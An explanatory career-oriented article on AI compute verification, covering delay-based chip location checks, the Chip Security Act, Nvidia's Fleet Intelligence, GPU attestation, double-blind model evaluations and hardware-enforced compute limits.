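# Verification and hardware-enabled governance research as a career

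## What this work tries to verify

In AI governance, verification means producing evidence about AI computation that an outsider can check without controlling the computers. The evidence usually concerns accelerators (also called AI chips), which are chips built for the arithmetic of AI, such as Nvidia's H100 GPU. A developer connects thousands of accelerators in a data center and uses them mainly for training and inference. A training run is the computation that sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. For example, the chips might process a large amount of text in batches and adjust the weights slightly after each batch. Inference is running the finished model to produce outputs, such as a chatbot's answers. A workload is whatever a set of chips is doing at a given time.

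Verification research focuses on chips because the other inputs to AI are hard to track. Anyone with access to a dataset or an algorithm can copy it without anything going missing. Chips are physical objects, and their supply chain has very few suppliers at the top. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) argues that this makes them the easiest input to govern. A United Nations brief (2025) adds that the computing power used for frontier training has doubled about every six months for a decade, so the largest projects need installations that are difficult to hide. A hardware-enabled mechanism is a feature of AI hardware, or of the software on it, that makes the hardware's location or use easier to verify or restrict. One example would be a feature that lets a chip report roughly where it is.

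### The operator and the verifier

The operator controls the chips and makes a claim about them, and the verifier, who does not control them, wants evidence for that claim. Many papers call the operator the "prover". Suppose a cloud company tells a government that 10,000 of its chips ran only an approved chatbot last month. The government could demand the code, logs and weights, but the company would then have to hand over its most valuable property. The company could offer a signed letter instead, but then the government would have to take its word for the claim.

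Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff, and it long predates AI. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States asked for seven. Seismographs could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspections were useful, but each one was also a chance to spy. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests.

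Verifiers also have secrets to protect. An auditor's test questions stop being useful once a developer can train a model on them, and a state that suspects cheating may not want to reveal which spy or satellite raised the suspicion.

In *Prioritizing Technical Governance Investments* (2025), Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative distinguishes two senses of verification. In computer science, it usually means checking whether a system the verifier controls was built correctly and has the desired properties. In governance, it means checking the same things about a system controlled by someone else, who is trying to signal that all is well. The verifier still faces all the technical difficulties of checking their own system, and must also cope with missing information and an operator who may have reason to mislead.

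Trager also argues that verification could reduce the pressure on competing developers to trade safety for performance. They face this tradeoff, for instance, when they decide how long to test a model before release. If a researcher finds a way to get more safety at every level of performance, competitors may use the gain to improve performance and end up no safer. A developer that could check that its rivals were also holding back would have less reason to use the gain this way. Trager makes this argument in a few minutes with a sketched graph, and it rests on reasoning about incentives, not on measurements.

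### Four claims and who asks about them

Most of the technical work addresses one of four claims:

- Where the chips are. An exporter might claim that a shipment of accelerators is still in the country named on its license.
- Which model is running. A company might claim that the model answering its customers is the one that passed a safety test.
- What a training run did and how large it was. A developer might claim that it used only the agreed data, or that the run stayed under an agreed number of arithmetic operations.
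- Whether undeclared computation exists. A state might claim that it has no secret data center, and that its known data centers did no work beyond what it reported.

Unlike the others, the last of these claims is negative, and an operator cannot directly show a verifier that a data center does not exist. Harack and colleagues describe a partial remedy that relies on chips being countable. If a verifier knows of 10,000 accelerators and has good evidence for what 95 percent of their capacity did over a month, then at most 500 chips' worth of work is unexplained. The remedy becomes less effective the more chips there are that the verifier doesn't know about.

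Export-control enforcers mostly ask the location question. *Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, says that large-scale smuggling undermines American controls on AI chips and assesses location checks as a remedy. Auditors and customers want to know which model they are dealing with. The parties to an international agreement might need answers to all four questions, and they face the most capable opponent. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets the standard that a method should work even against a state determined to conceal violations. A check good enough for a hospital buying an AI service may fall far short of that standard.

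Even perfect verification that a chip complies with a rule doesn't show that the rule achieves its purpose. When the United States first restricted chip exports in October 2022, the rules set a performance threshold. Within months, Nvidia was selling Chinese customers a chip of the same underlying design with one specification changed to fall below the threshold, as the careers charity 80,000 Hours recounts in *Technical governance*. Confirming the specification of every one of those chips would not have made the rule more effective. Baker and colleagues treat the choice of rules as a separate, unsolved problem.

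### Why computation is harder to inspect than uranium

People who want international limits on AI often point to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how, under the main nonproliferation treaties, states declare how much nuclear material they have and where, and inspectors measure it. Inspection is easier because uranium for weapons differs measurably from uranium for power. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent of the isotope uranium-235, fuel for most power reactors 3 to 5 percent, and a weapon typically around 90 percent. Inspectors can also wipe equipment with a cloth and send the cloth to a laboratory, where stray particles may show how far somebody enriched the uranium, sometimes years afterwards.

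An AI accelerator keeps no lasting trace of the work it has done. Inference, permitted training and forbidden training all consist largely of multiplying big tables of numbers. The next job overwrites the chip's memory, and the product is a file that the operator can delete or copy to another country. Harack and colleagues attribute the difficulty to computation being "universal and fungible", meaning that any suitable chip can do a given piece of work and nobody can tell from the result which chip did it. A satellite photograph can show the rough size of a data center but not its workload. Running chips do give off signs of their activity, for example in their power draw and network traffic, but these are lost unless somebody records them at the time.

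AMC Insights (2026), a publication from Uppsala University, points out that the chemical weapon sarin has no civilian use, whereas a cluster of GPUs can train both medical models and cyberweapons. An inspector looking for sarin only has to check whether it is present, but an inspector in a data center may have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, which some older inspection procedures never required.

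Nuclear inspection has also been difficult. The same centrifuges can make reactor fuel and bomb material. Baker reports that an inspection system designed around declared facilities repeatedly failed to find undeclared ones, and that Iraq came close to a weapon despite it. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, Miles Brundage, who works on AI auditing, judges large-scale enrichment easier to check than a decision to build a bomb. He suspects that AI will similarly have easy and hard cases, and thinks the world's ten largest data centers would be far easier to track than the top thousand. Baker concluded in 2023 that the problems of verifying rules on large-scale training could be reduced to a level already managed in nuclear arms control, provided that preparations were made, above all developing a secure, private and affordable way to check the chips.

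### Evidence that keeps secrets

A finished computation leaves little evidence behind, so the operator has to produce it while the computation is running, in a form that reveals as little else as possible. Four tools for this come up repeatedly.

An attestation is a signed statement by a device about its identity, software or state. The manufacturer places a secret key in the chip, and the chip uses that key to sign a short message, such as a statement that it is a genuine H100 running a certain version of its internal software. The verifier checks the signature with a matching public key that it trusts. This check relies on the manufacturer being trustworthy and on nobody having extracted the secret key from the chip. A Chinese verifier might well not trust the manufacturer of an American chip.

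A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that keeps data secret from the machine's owner and can attest to what code it is running. Using one is called confidential computing. An auditor could load secret test questions into the environment, and a developer could load secret model weights. A program that both had read beforehand would then run the test and release only the score.

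A commitment is a short cryptographic value that fixes data without revealing it. In a common construction, the operator takes the weights *w*, adds a random number *r*, and publishes *c = H(w, r)*, where *H* is a hash function that turns a file of any size into a short string. The operator cannot feasibly find different weights that give the same *c*, so it cannot later claim that a different model is the one it committed to. The verifier cannot work out the weights from *c*.

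Commitments let a verifier check a workload after it has run. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a scheme in which the operator keeps the full records of its workload and the verifier holds commitments to them. Later the verifier picks some records at random, and the operator must put them into a secure environment for checking. Part of the check is recomputation, which means repeating a sample of the declared work to see whether the results match. The sample can be small. If 1 percent of the records are false and the check catches every false record it examines, 300 random picks will turn up at least one about 95 percent of the time.

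A zero-knowledge proof shows that somebody did a computation correctly without revealing anything else about its secret inputs. Suppose a customer sends a question *x* and receives an answer *y*. The operator can prove that it knows secret weights that match the published commitment *c* and produce *y* from *x*. Jason Morton, a mathematician who left Penn State for a time to build a company around the idea, told Fortune (2023) that such a proof shows everyone that "the model that they think is running is the one that's running". Because the assurance comes from mathematics, the customer doesn't have to trust the chipmaker. The extra computation makes such proofs impractical for now, so the MIRI paper relies on recomputation in the meantime.

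### From proposals to prototypes

Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, a 2026 post from a hardware engineering firm, dates the field's start to 2020, when researchers from companies and universities called for applying existing knowledge of computer security, hardware and cryptography to AI. More specific proposals followed in 2023, including Baker's nuclear study and Yonadav Shavit's paper on checking training runs through the chips themselves. Scher's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) surveyed methods for three example policy goals. Long feasibility reports came out in 2025, including those by Harack and colleagues and by Baker and colleagues, who warned that many of the technologies they described did not exist yet or had not faced serious attack.

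Hardware prototypes appeared in 2026. Amodo is building a pilot recomputation system on a rack of Nvidia H200s. The startup Lucid Computing runs a test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes its findings, including failures. These descriptions come from the companies themselves, and a rack is much smaller than a data center. Interest has nonetheless grown quickly. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build tools for slowing development, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. In August, Perrigo (2026), in *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*, still described the people building these tools as "a small group of engineers".

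Researchers do not all agree on what to build first. One option is to show that monitored chips perform only inference with permitted models, which would support a worldwide pause on training. Another is to check that training stays within agreed limits, which is probably harder but would let some training continue. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, sees growing interest in starting with the first option and warns against putting most of the field's effort into it.

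### The other "verification engineer"

A job search for "verification engineer" will mostly return jobs in a different profession. In the semiconductor industry, design verification means checking that a chip's design meets its specification before a factory makes the chip. The engineers write simulated test environments, often in a language called SystemVerilog, run huge numbers of inputs through a model of the circuit, and track which parts of the design their tests have reached. In Trager's terms, they interrogate a system that their own employer controls. The job market for this work is far larger than the one for AI governance. An advertisement that asks for SystemVerilog and "coverage closure" is almost certainly for design verification, while one that mentions remote attestation or an untrusted operator may belong to the governance field.

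The skills overlap in places. One open problem that Baker and colleagues list is how to scan a manufactured chip's physical layout and confirm that it matches the design's source code, which would help a verifier rule out hidden circuits. A design verification engineer already knows how to read that source code, but may not know how to work on the assumption that the manufacturer is lying.

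## Locating exported chips: the Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require chip companies to provide evidence of where their exported accelerators are. Smugglers get around American limits on sales to China and some other countries by buying chips through countries where the sale is legal. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, described the usual scheme in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company in a place such as Malaysia imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. A shipment may contain a handful of GPUs or 10,000. A Financial Times investigation cited in the article found that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips reached China within three months. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls,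 has too few resources to trace such shipments manually.

Members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. It would require exporters to track chips after the chips leave the country. The most commonly discussed method for locating a chip measures how quickly it responds to a message.

### How reply time bounds distance

Satellite navigation is a poor fit for this job, because GPS signals are too weak to reach into data centers and are easy to fake. A delay-based check relies instead on the fact that no signal can exceed a known speed. It works like this:

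1. A server at a known place, called a landmark, generates a new random number, sends it to the chip and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that no other chip holds, and sends the signature back.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature against the public key that the manufacturer has on record for that chip.
4. The server turns the elapsed time into a maximum distance.

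The number has to be new each time so that nobody can have the chip sign it in advance.

Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers per second, or two thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. Call this speed *v* and the round-trip time *t*. The message and its reply together covered at most *v · t*, so the distance *d* from the server to the chip is at most half of that:

*d ≤ v · t / 2*

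If the reply arrives after 8 milliseconds, the chip is at most 200,000 × 0.008 / 2 = 800 kilometers away. Radio signals travel through air at nearly 300,000 kilometers per second, so a verifier who cannot rule out a radio link along the route should use that speed, which raises the limit to 1,200 kilometers.

The chip is usually much closer than the limit. Cables take indirect routes, network equipment briefly holds messages, and the chip needs time to compute its signature. If these delays took up 5 of the 8 milliseconds, the chip would be no more than 300 kilometers away, but the server can measure only the total. Ordinary delays can only make a reply later, so the verifier can repeat the test a hundred times and use the fastest reply, which gives the tightest limit.

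### Why the landmarks must be close to the chips

An operator can delay a chip's reply but can't make it arrive sooner than the signal could travel. A fast reply therefore proves that the chip is near the server, but a slow one doesn't prove that it is far away. A reply after 60 milliseconds shows only that the chip is within 6,000 kilometers, and it might be in the next building on a congested network. So a landmark server in Beijing could never show that a chip is outside China.

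The verifier needs landmarks near the places where the chips are supposed to be, but far enough from forbidden territory that the circle around each landmark stays clear of the border. If the nearest forbidden territory is *s* kilometers from the landmark, the reply has to arrive in less than *2s / v*. Kuala Lumpur is roughly 1,900 kilometers from Hainan, the closest Chinese province, so a reply to a landmark there in less than about 19 milliseconds rules out China. Hanoi is only about 130 kilometers from the Chinese border, so a landmark there would need a reply within 1.3 milliseconds, and computing the signature might take up much of that time. In such places, the verifier may need a landmark inside the data center or an inspector who visits it.

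Several landmarks narrow the location further, because the chip must lie inside all of their circles. The result is still only an area, but that is precise enough for a rule about countries, and it suits customers who don't want to disclose exactly where their equipment is.

IAPS estimated that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. It also estimated that the necessary update to the chips' firmware, the low-level software built into a device, might cost less than $1 million. These sums are small next to the reported value of the smuggled chips. They may even be too high, since a demonstration on Nvidia H100s used servers rented from Google's cloud as landmarks. Transformer reports that the demonstration succeeded and that companies already use the technique commercially, but gives no figures for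 accuracy or false alarms. The demonstration shows that existing chips can run the check, but it didn't test the check against someone determined to defeat it.

### What the check assumes about keys

Strictly speaking, a delay-based check locates a key rather than the chip itself. Like any attestation, it depends on an honest manufacturer and on the key never having left the chip. If someone copied the key, a correct and fast reply would show where the copy was. The verifier must also be sure that nobody has moved the landmark.

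Nvidia's recent data-center GPUs already support attestation, so the check does not need a new chip design. James Petrie, a compute security expert at the Future of Life Institute, told Transformer that Nvidia's own documentation describes the necessary key as already embedded in the processors. (The institute gives money to Transformer's publisher, as the article discloses.)

Even with a safe key, a reply is evidence of the chip's location only at that moment. The chip could be moved after it passes, so the verifier must repeat the check often enough to notice. A chip that stops answering might be in another country, but it might also be switched off or broken. The check also doesn't show who is using the chip. A Chinese company can rent accelerators in a Malaysian data center over the internet, and they will all pass. The Commerce Department addressed that practice in separate rules on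 remote access in November 2026.

### Nvidia's own location software

In December 2025, Reuters reported that Nvidia had built location software and shown it privately. Heise's *Nvidia working on tracking function for AI chips against smuggling*, which relayed the report, says the software estimates a chip's position from delays in its communication with other servers. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* adds that it uses the GPU's confidential computing features. Nvidia described the product as a tool for managing large numbers of GPUs. Customers install a small program that reports on the health, use and configuration of their chips. The service, now called Fleet Intelligence, also checks cryptographically that the GPUs are genuine and unaltered. Nvidia stressed that the service was optional and that its GPUs contained no hardware tracking technology.

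Optional software is weak against smuggling because a smuggler has no reason to install it. An honest customer can use it to show that its 5,000 chips are in Singapore, but a chip that was never enrolled does not appear in the records. If every buyer in some group must enroll its chips, however, a chip that drops out of the records gives investigators a reason to ask where it went.

Nvidia moved in that direction on November 30, 2026, when it announced that it would require its Fleet Intelligence software at "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs) outside the United States. The records will support audits by BIS, and Nvidia will continue to visit customer sites after delivery. More than 100,000 data-center GPUs already use the software. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software uses communication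 delays to judge whether chips are at authorized sites. The announcement doesn't cover large established cloud companies or firms that buy chips for their own use, and a company policy is easier to reverse than a law. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the announcement came a day before three days of congressional hearings began, and that Bloomberg saw it as a shift from Nvidia's earlier opposition to tighter controls.

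### What the bill would require

Before the bill was introduced, Representative Bill Foster of Illinois told Reuters that he wanted rules to track chips and to prevent chips without a proper license from starting up. The bill introduced in May 2025 required only the tracking. Foster sponsored it in the House with Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, and others, while Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Senate version. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan also called for the government to explore location verification.

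The House text is available in AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies. It is short and strict. Within 180 days of enactment, the Secretary of Commerce would have had to require location verification on every covered chip before export. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026. In June, Huizenga offered a longer version as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill. The text of Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, differs from the original in several ways that matter:

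| | Bill of May 2025 | Amendment of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the requirement | 180 days after enactment | One year, following a report to Congress at 210 days and draft rules at 270 days |
| What exporters must be able to verify | The chip's location | That nobody has illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern" |
| Methods | Location verification by any feasible technique | On-site audits, statements by trusted companies, delay-based checks, or other methods the Secretary accepts |
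| Reports of trouble | License holders must report credible signs of diversion or tampering | The final rule may require reports when a check fails |
| Stronger measures to study later | Include checks on workloads and ways to alter how smuggled chips function | Does not name either of these |
| Waiver | None | Available on grounds that include an undue burden on US competitiveness, with 30 days' notice to Congress |

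The list of methods is the amendment's most important change, because it means an exporter might never have to run a delay-based check. If the Secretary agreed, an American cloud company with continuous control over its chips abroad could instead periodically confirm that all of them were accounted for. The amendment calls these confirmations "attestations", but they are statements by a company, not messages signed by a chip. The Secretary could also set different requirements for different regions and buyers, such as delay-based checks where smuggling is common and annual audits elsewhere.

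The requirement has also become weaker. In the March version, quoted in Rehman (2026), *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, it applied "to the maximum extent practicable". In the June version, it applied only as far as it was consistent with the Secretary's own recommendations to Congress. The Commerce Department could still write strict checks, but it could more easily justify doing little.

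The amendment provides that nothing in it should be "construed to direct the Secretary" to require features that could hinder a chip's function, such as a kill switch or geofencing (which would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area), or location checks that need physical changes to hardware. The Secretary would therefore have no duty under this law to require such features. The wording is not a ban, although several news reports describe the bill as if it forbade kill switches. Another clause leaves the Secretary's powers under other export laws intact. The requirements would not apply to chips inside the United States, chips that are not meant for data centers, or factories that make chips designed by others.

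The amendment would create a lot of research work. Every year for several years, Commerce would have to assess possible improvements, including their effect on chip performance and any security weaknesses they might introduce. It would also have to estimate the cost of defeating each method on a large scale. That cost is probably the most useful number for judging a location check, and estimating it would require people who know how to attack hardware.

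The House passed its defense bill on July 22, 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026). Negotiations then turned to a package of three export measures: the Chip Security Act; the AI Overwatch Act, which would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months; and the MATCH Act, which would restrict chipmaking equipment. Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reports that on December 3 Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, gave the last approval the package needed. As of December 4, the final text had not come out and the measure was not law. Faisal describes the Chip Security Act as requiring "location tracking or inventory monitoring", which suggests that the bill still allows a choice of methods.

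### The arguments over the bill

The sponsors' main argument is that the government cannot enforce a rule about where chips go if it cannot track them past the first port. The 2025 bill also presents tracking as a way to loosen other controls. If Commerce could check where chips were, it could allow larger and faster shipments to friendly countries it now treats with caution. Evidence that chips are being diverted has since become stronger. In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion. At the Senate hearing on December 3, 2026, he acknowledged that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China.

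The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, has opposed the bill throughout. In July 2025 it joined other industry groups in a letter that called the tracking requirements burdensome and asked for a technical feasibility review before any legislation. In March 2026 it called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The June amendment partly meets the association's request by requiring Commerce to study feasibility and cost first. With Fleet Intelligence running on more than 100,000 GPUs, it is now hard to argue that tracking is infeasible when customers cooperate, though it is still fair to call these checks untested against smugglers.

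Foster has said that Nvidia never shared the doubts about feasibility. In an interview that MIT Technology Review published on November 12, 2026, he said the company's representatives had told him privately that they could implement the measures. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) quotes his recollection of their reaction: "yeah, of course we can do this". He added that they never put anything in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. Foster is a sponsor of the bill and the only public witness to these conversations, so his account would be weak evidence on its own, but it fits well with Nvidia's decision, less than three weeks after the interview was published, to make its location software compulsory for some customers.

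Other critics worry that any new feature that responds to outside messages gives attackers another target, and that a flaw in it could affect every data center using the same chips. The risk depends on the design. A delay-based check only needs the chip to sign a random number, so it need not expose any data the chip is processing. Fleet Intelligence sends considerably more, including how heavily each GPU is used, to a cloud service outside the customer's control. A foreign company might reasonably object to that even if it were willing to prove which country its chips were in.

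In 2025 China's cybersecurity agency questioned Nvidia about whether its products contained backdoors, or hidden means of access, that the United States could use. Nvidia said its chips had no backdoors or kill switches, which let someone disable a chip remotely. A delay-based check requires neither, and the 2025 bill did not require them either. But the suspicion had some basis. Foster had openly proposed stopping unlicensed chips from starting up, and Tom's Hardware described the American proposals as a way to disable chips remotely. A customer in Beijing who read such reports had little reason to assume that the United States would stop at location checks. In July 2026, when the three measures were moving toward the defense bill, Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

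This suspicion is a commercial problem for Nvidia whether or not it is justified. If foreign buyers see American chips as surveillance devices, some may turn to Huawei or other Chinese suppliers, and the United States would lose the sales and the ability to track the chips those buyers use. Chinese accelerators were still well behind in quality and quantity when Transformer weighed this argument in 2025. The amendment's waiver addresses the possibility that they catch up by requiring the Secretary to consider whether enough foreign chips fall outside the rules to make the rules pointless.

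Some people who favor tracking think the bill has become too weak. Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal experience, points out that the inspections it lists are only "periodic". This criticism seems right. An operator who knows when the inspectors are coming can prepare for them, which is why nuclear inspectors also make visits at random or on short notice. Commerce could fix this in the detailed rules without another vote in Congress. Rehman also objects to the longer deadlines, but these are upper limits and Commerce could move faster.

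### Who did the work

Policy researchers at think tanks did much of the early public work. Researchers at IAPS explained how delay-based checks would work, counted the landmarks and estimated the costs. This work takes less mathematics than cryptographic research, but it requires a working knowledge of networks and chip security, and of how export licenses and smuggling routes operate. Petrie contributed by reading a manufacturer's technical documentation closely enough to notice that the key was already there.

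To turn a measurement into legal duties, members of Congress and their staff had to decide which chips to cover, whom to hold responsible and what should happen when a chip fails to respond. Foster was unusually prepared for this because he had designed several computer chips during an earlier career as a scientist. He told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia representatives had worked with him on the technical questions.

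Engineers at Nvidia built the only location system for AI chips known to run at this scale. The skills involved can be inferred from the components Nvidia lists: a program that runs on customers' machines, tools for monitoring GPUs, and a remote service that checks signed statements from the chips. Firms that sell delay-based location for other purposes also have relevant experience, particularly with the irregular delays of real networks.

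Some of the newest positions are in compliance. Nvidia announced in November that it was looking outside the company for a chief compliance officer who will report to both Huang and the board. It is also forming a national security team of people with government experience. If the amendment's consultation rules become law, the Commerce Department will have to seek advice from specialists in firmware, hardware security, privacy, export compliance and other fields.

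## Trusted execution and chips that enforce rules

A chip that signs a random number for a location check can also sign a description of the software it is running. An auditor can use this description to confirm that a secret test ran on a computer nobody could look into. Nvidia already sells accelerators that support such audits. A more ambitious proposal, which has mostly not been built, would attach a second processor to each accelerator to check the accelerator's work against agreed rules and stop the accelerator if it broke them.

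### How an accelerator attests to its state

Nvidia publishes few details of its confidential computing system. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed how it works on the H100 by reading patents, adding monitoring code to Nvidia's open-source drivers and intercepting messages between driver and chip. Attestation works roughly like this:

1. During manufacturing, Nvidia burns a unique secret key into microscopic fuses on the chip. Only a security processor inside the GPU can read it. Nvidia also signs a certificate that vouches for the matching public key.
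2. When the chip starts, unchangeable code checks Nvidia's signature on the next piece of firmware before running it. That piece then checks the one after it, and so on. The chip also computes hashes of the firmware, called measurements.
3. The chip combines the fused secret *s* with firmware measurements *m* to derive an attestation key, *k = f(s, m)*. Different firmware therefore produces a different key. The fused key signs a certificate for the new one.
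4. The verifier asks for a report and includes a new random number, so that nobody can reuse an old report. The chip returns up to 64 measurements of its firmware and settings, signed with the attestation key.
5. The verifier follows a chain of five certificates up to Nvidia's root certificate, using its own copy of the root, and asks an Nvidia service whether the company has revoked any of them. It then downloads Nvidia's list of expected measurements and compares them with the report. A single mismatch means that the chip fails.

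The GPU relies on a trusted execution environment on an Intel or AMD processor, which signs a separate report covering the operating system and programs. A verifier needs both reports because the GPU's report covers only that chip and its firmware.

A measurement is useful only if the verifier knows which software it belongs to. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) recommends reproducible builds, which let anyone turn the published source code into exactly the same file and so get the same hash. If an operator substituted different software, one honest person could expose it by rebuilding the file and publishing the mismatch.

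### What the verifier learns

If every check passes, the verifier has good evidence that a genuine chip with approved firmware is attached to a machine that started with known software. The software might still contain a mistake or leak data. The report also doesn't identify the AI model, unless the software hashes the weights as it loads them and includes the hash in the report.

A report from one chip also doesn't cover the thousands of others in a data center. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) point out that attested software can make records of a workload hard to fake but can't stop an operator from running other workloads without that software. Attestation is therefore better evidence that a particular test took place than that no other workload ran.

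Gu and colleagues also looked for leaks in the H100. With confidential computing switched on, 1,042 of the control settings they scanned from outside (0.22 percent) returned nonzero values, and Nvidia has not published what these mean. The contents of commands sent to the chip's management processor were encrypted, but some accompanying information was not, so an attacker could read or change it. The researchers reported the problems to Nvidia. They could not assess the main route for users' computations because Nvidia keeps that software closed.

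### An audit with secrets on both sides

Auditors have good reason to worry that their test questions will end up in training data. Trask and colleagues cite a study that found strong evidence of leaked test data in about half of the 31 models it examined. Sending questions through a developer's ordinary interface lets the developer see them, even if a contract forbids keeping them.

OpenMined, a nonprofit, makes PySyft, open-source software that lets both sides use a trusted execution environment together. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) reports that outside auditors used PySyft to test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a Google DeepMind model. One auditor was AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing, which used unreleased questions from the benchmark organization MLCommons on subjects such as cyberattacks and self-harm. The other was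 Singapore's AI Safety Institute, which used its own questions about harmful content in a Singaporean context.

The procedure has five main steps:

1. One party rents a protected environment in the cloud and starts it. This party can switch the environment off but has no other special powers.
2. Both parties request signed reports and check what software is running.
3. The developer uploads the weights and the code that runs the model, and the auditor uploads the questions and the code that scores the answers. Each sends its files over an encrypted connection that ends inside the environment.
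4. Each party reviews the other's code and approves it.
5. The environment runs the test and releases the result to whoever the parties agreed should receive it.

The code is difficult to review because it may itself contain trade secrets. The design lets each party black out sensitive parts, while a tool confirms that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list. These are basic operations, such as adding two tables of numbers, that cannot send data out of the environment. The auditor therefore knows the hidden code can't leak the questions, even without knowing what it does.

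Google could not fully meet this standard in the pilot. Removing all of Gemini's proprietary functions would have taken too much engineering work, so some code could not be inspected or checked against the list. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Outsiders also could not rebuild the operating system exactly, and Google's own service signed and verified the attestation report.

Trask and colleagues say that breaking the protection would generally require the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer to collude. In this pilot, the cloud provider was also the company being tested, and it helped run the verification. The pilot is good evidence that a developer and an auditor will entrust real secrets to such a system, but much weaker evidence that the system would stop a developer determined to see the questions.

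The pilot was still a large advance on the 2024 trial described in OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. In that trial, Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute used an old public model, GPT-2, and five rows of a biology dataset, so neither side put anything sensitive at risk. Trask and colleagues now consider legal agreements and code review a bigger obstacle than the extra computation, which they put at less than 5 percent.

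### A second processor that checks the first

An operator has to agree to a confidential audit, and can run anything it likes on the same chips afterwards. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, would build the checks into the hardware. David Dalrymple, who is known as davidad, came up with the original concept, and Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, developed it in a report for the British research agency ARIA. The design has three main parts:

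- A guarantee processor, which is a small open-source chip that monitors the accelerator, checks its work against rules and signs statements about the results.
- An interlock, which places the guarantee processor on the accelerator's data path, so that data and instructions have to pass through it.
- A secure enclosure around both chips, which reveals or responds to any attempt to open it.

The device could be used only for proving claims, such as that a training run stayed below a limit, without revealing the run's exact size. It could also enforce rules by refusing to run a forbidden workload. Tamper evidence is enough for proving claims, because an inspector will eventually see that someone opened the enclosure. For enforcement, the enclosure would also have to disable the accelerator when someone broke in, since otherwise an owner who didn't mind being caught could open it and carry on.

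The guarantee processor can be much less powerful than the accelerator because it only has to check samples. In one version, the developer's software declares each operation, and the guarantee processor recomputes randomly chosen parts of the results. Petrie and Aarne suggest making it about as fast as one of the 192 computing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip, or about half a percent of the chip's computing power.

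Suppose the rule is that no training run may use more than 10²⁶ operations. Many chips contribute to a run, and simply adding their totals would count some work twice. If chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does another 1,000 and sends it back, B's running total is 3,000. Adding that to A's own 2,000 would give 5,000, although the chips did only 3,000 operations. Petrie and Aarne avoid this by sending a table along with the data that lists each chip's contribution separately. Each interlock keeps the highest count *nᵢ* it has seen for each chip *i* and calculates

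*N = n₁ + n₂ + n₃ + …*

In the example, this gives 2,000 + 1,000 = 3,000. A table covering a million chips would take only about 30 megabytes. The interlock would halt the work when *N* reached the limit. Data from outside the cluster might contain the results of earlier computation, so an auditor would have to vouch for it or the system would have to delay its use, perhaps by months.

The best place for the interlock is inside the accelerator, where it would be hardest to bypass. This would need Nvidia's help, and Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with a built-in interlock would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier development. They recommend starting with the network card that connects a server to the rest of the data center, because a company other than Nvidia could supply a replacement. The card also handles less data. Encrypting everything that passes between an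 H100 and its memory would take about 11 percent of the chip's computing power, compared with about 0.5 percent for the slower connection that leads to the network. However, a network card can monitor less of what happens inside the server.

No version of this design can enforce rules that depend only on the user's intent. For example, a model searching software for security flaws does the same computation whether its user wants to repair the flaws or exploit them.

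### Licenses, cluster limits and their open questions

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines simpler mechanisms that could do parts of the same job. The report came out of a 2024 workshop for researchers in hardware security, machine learning and policy.

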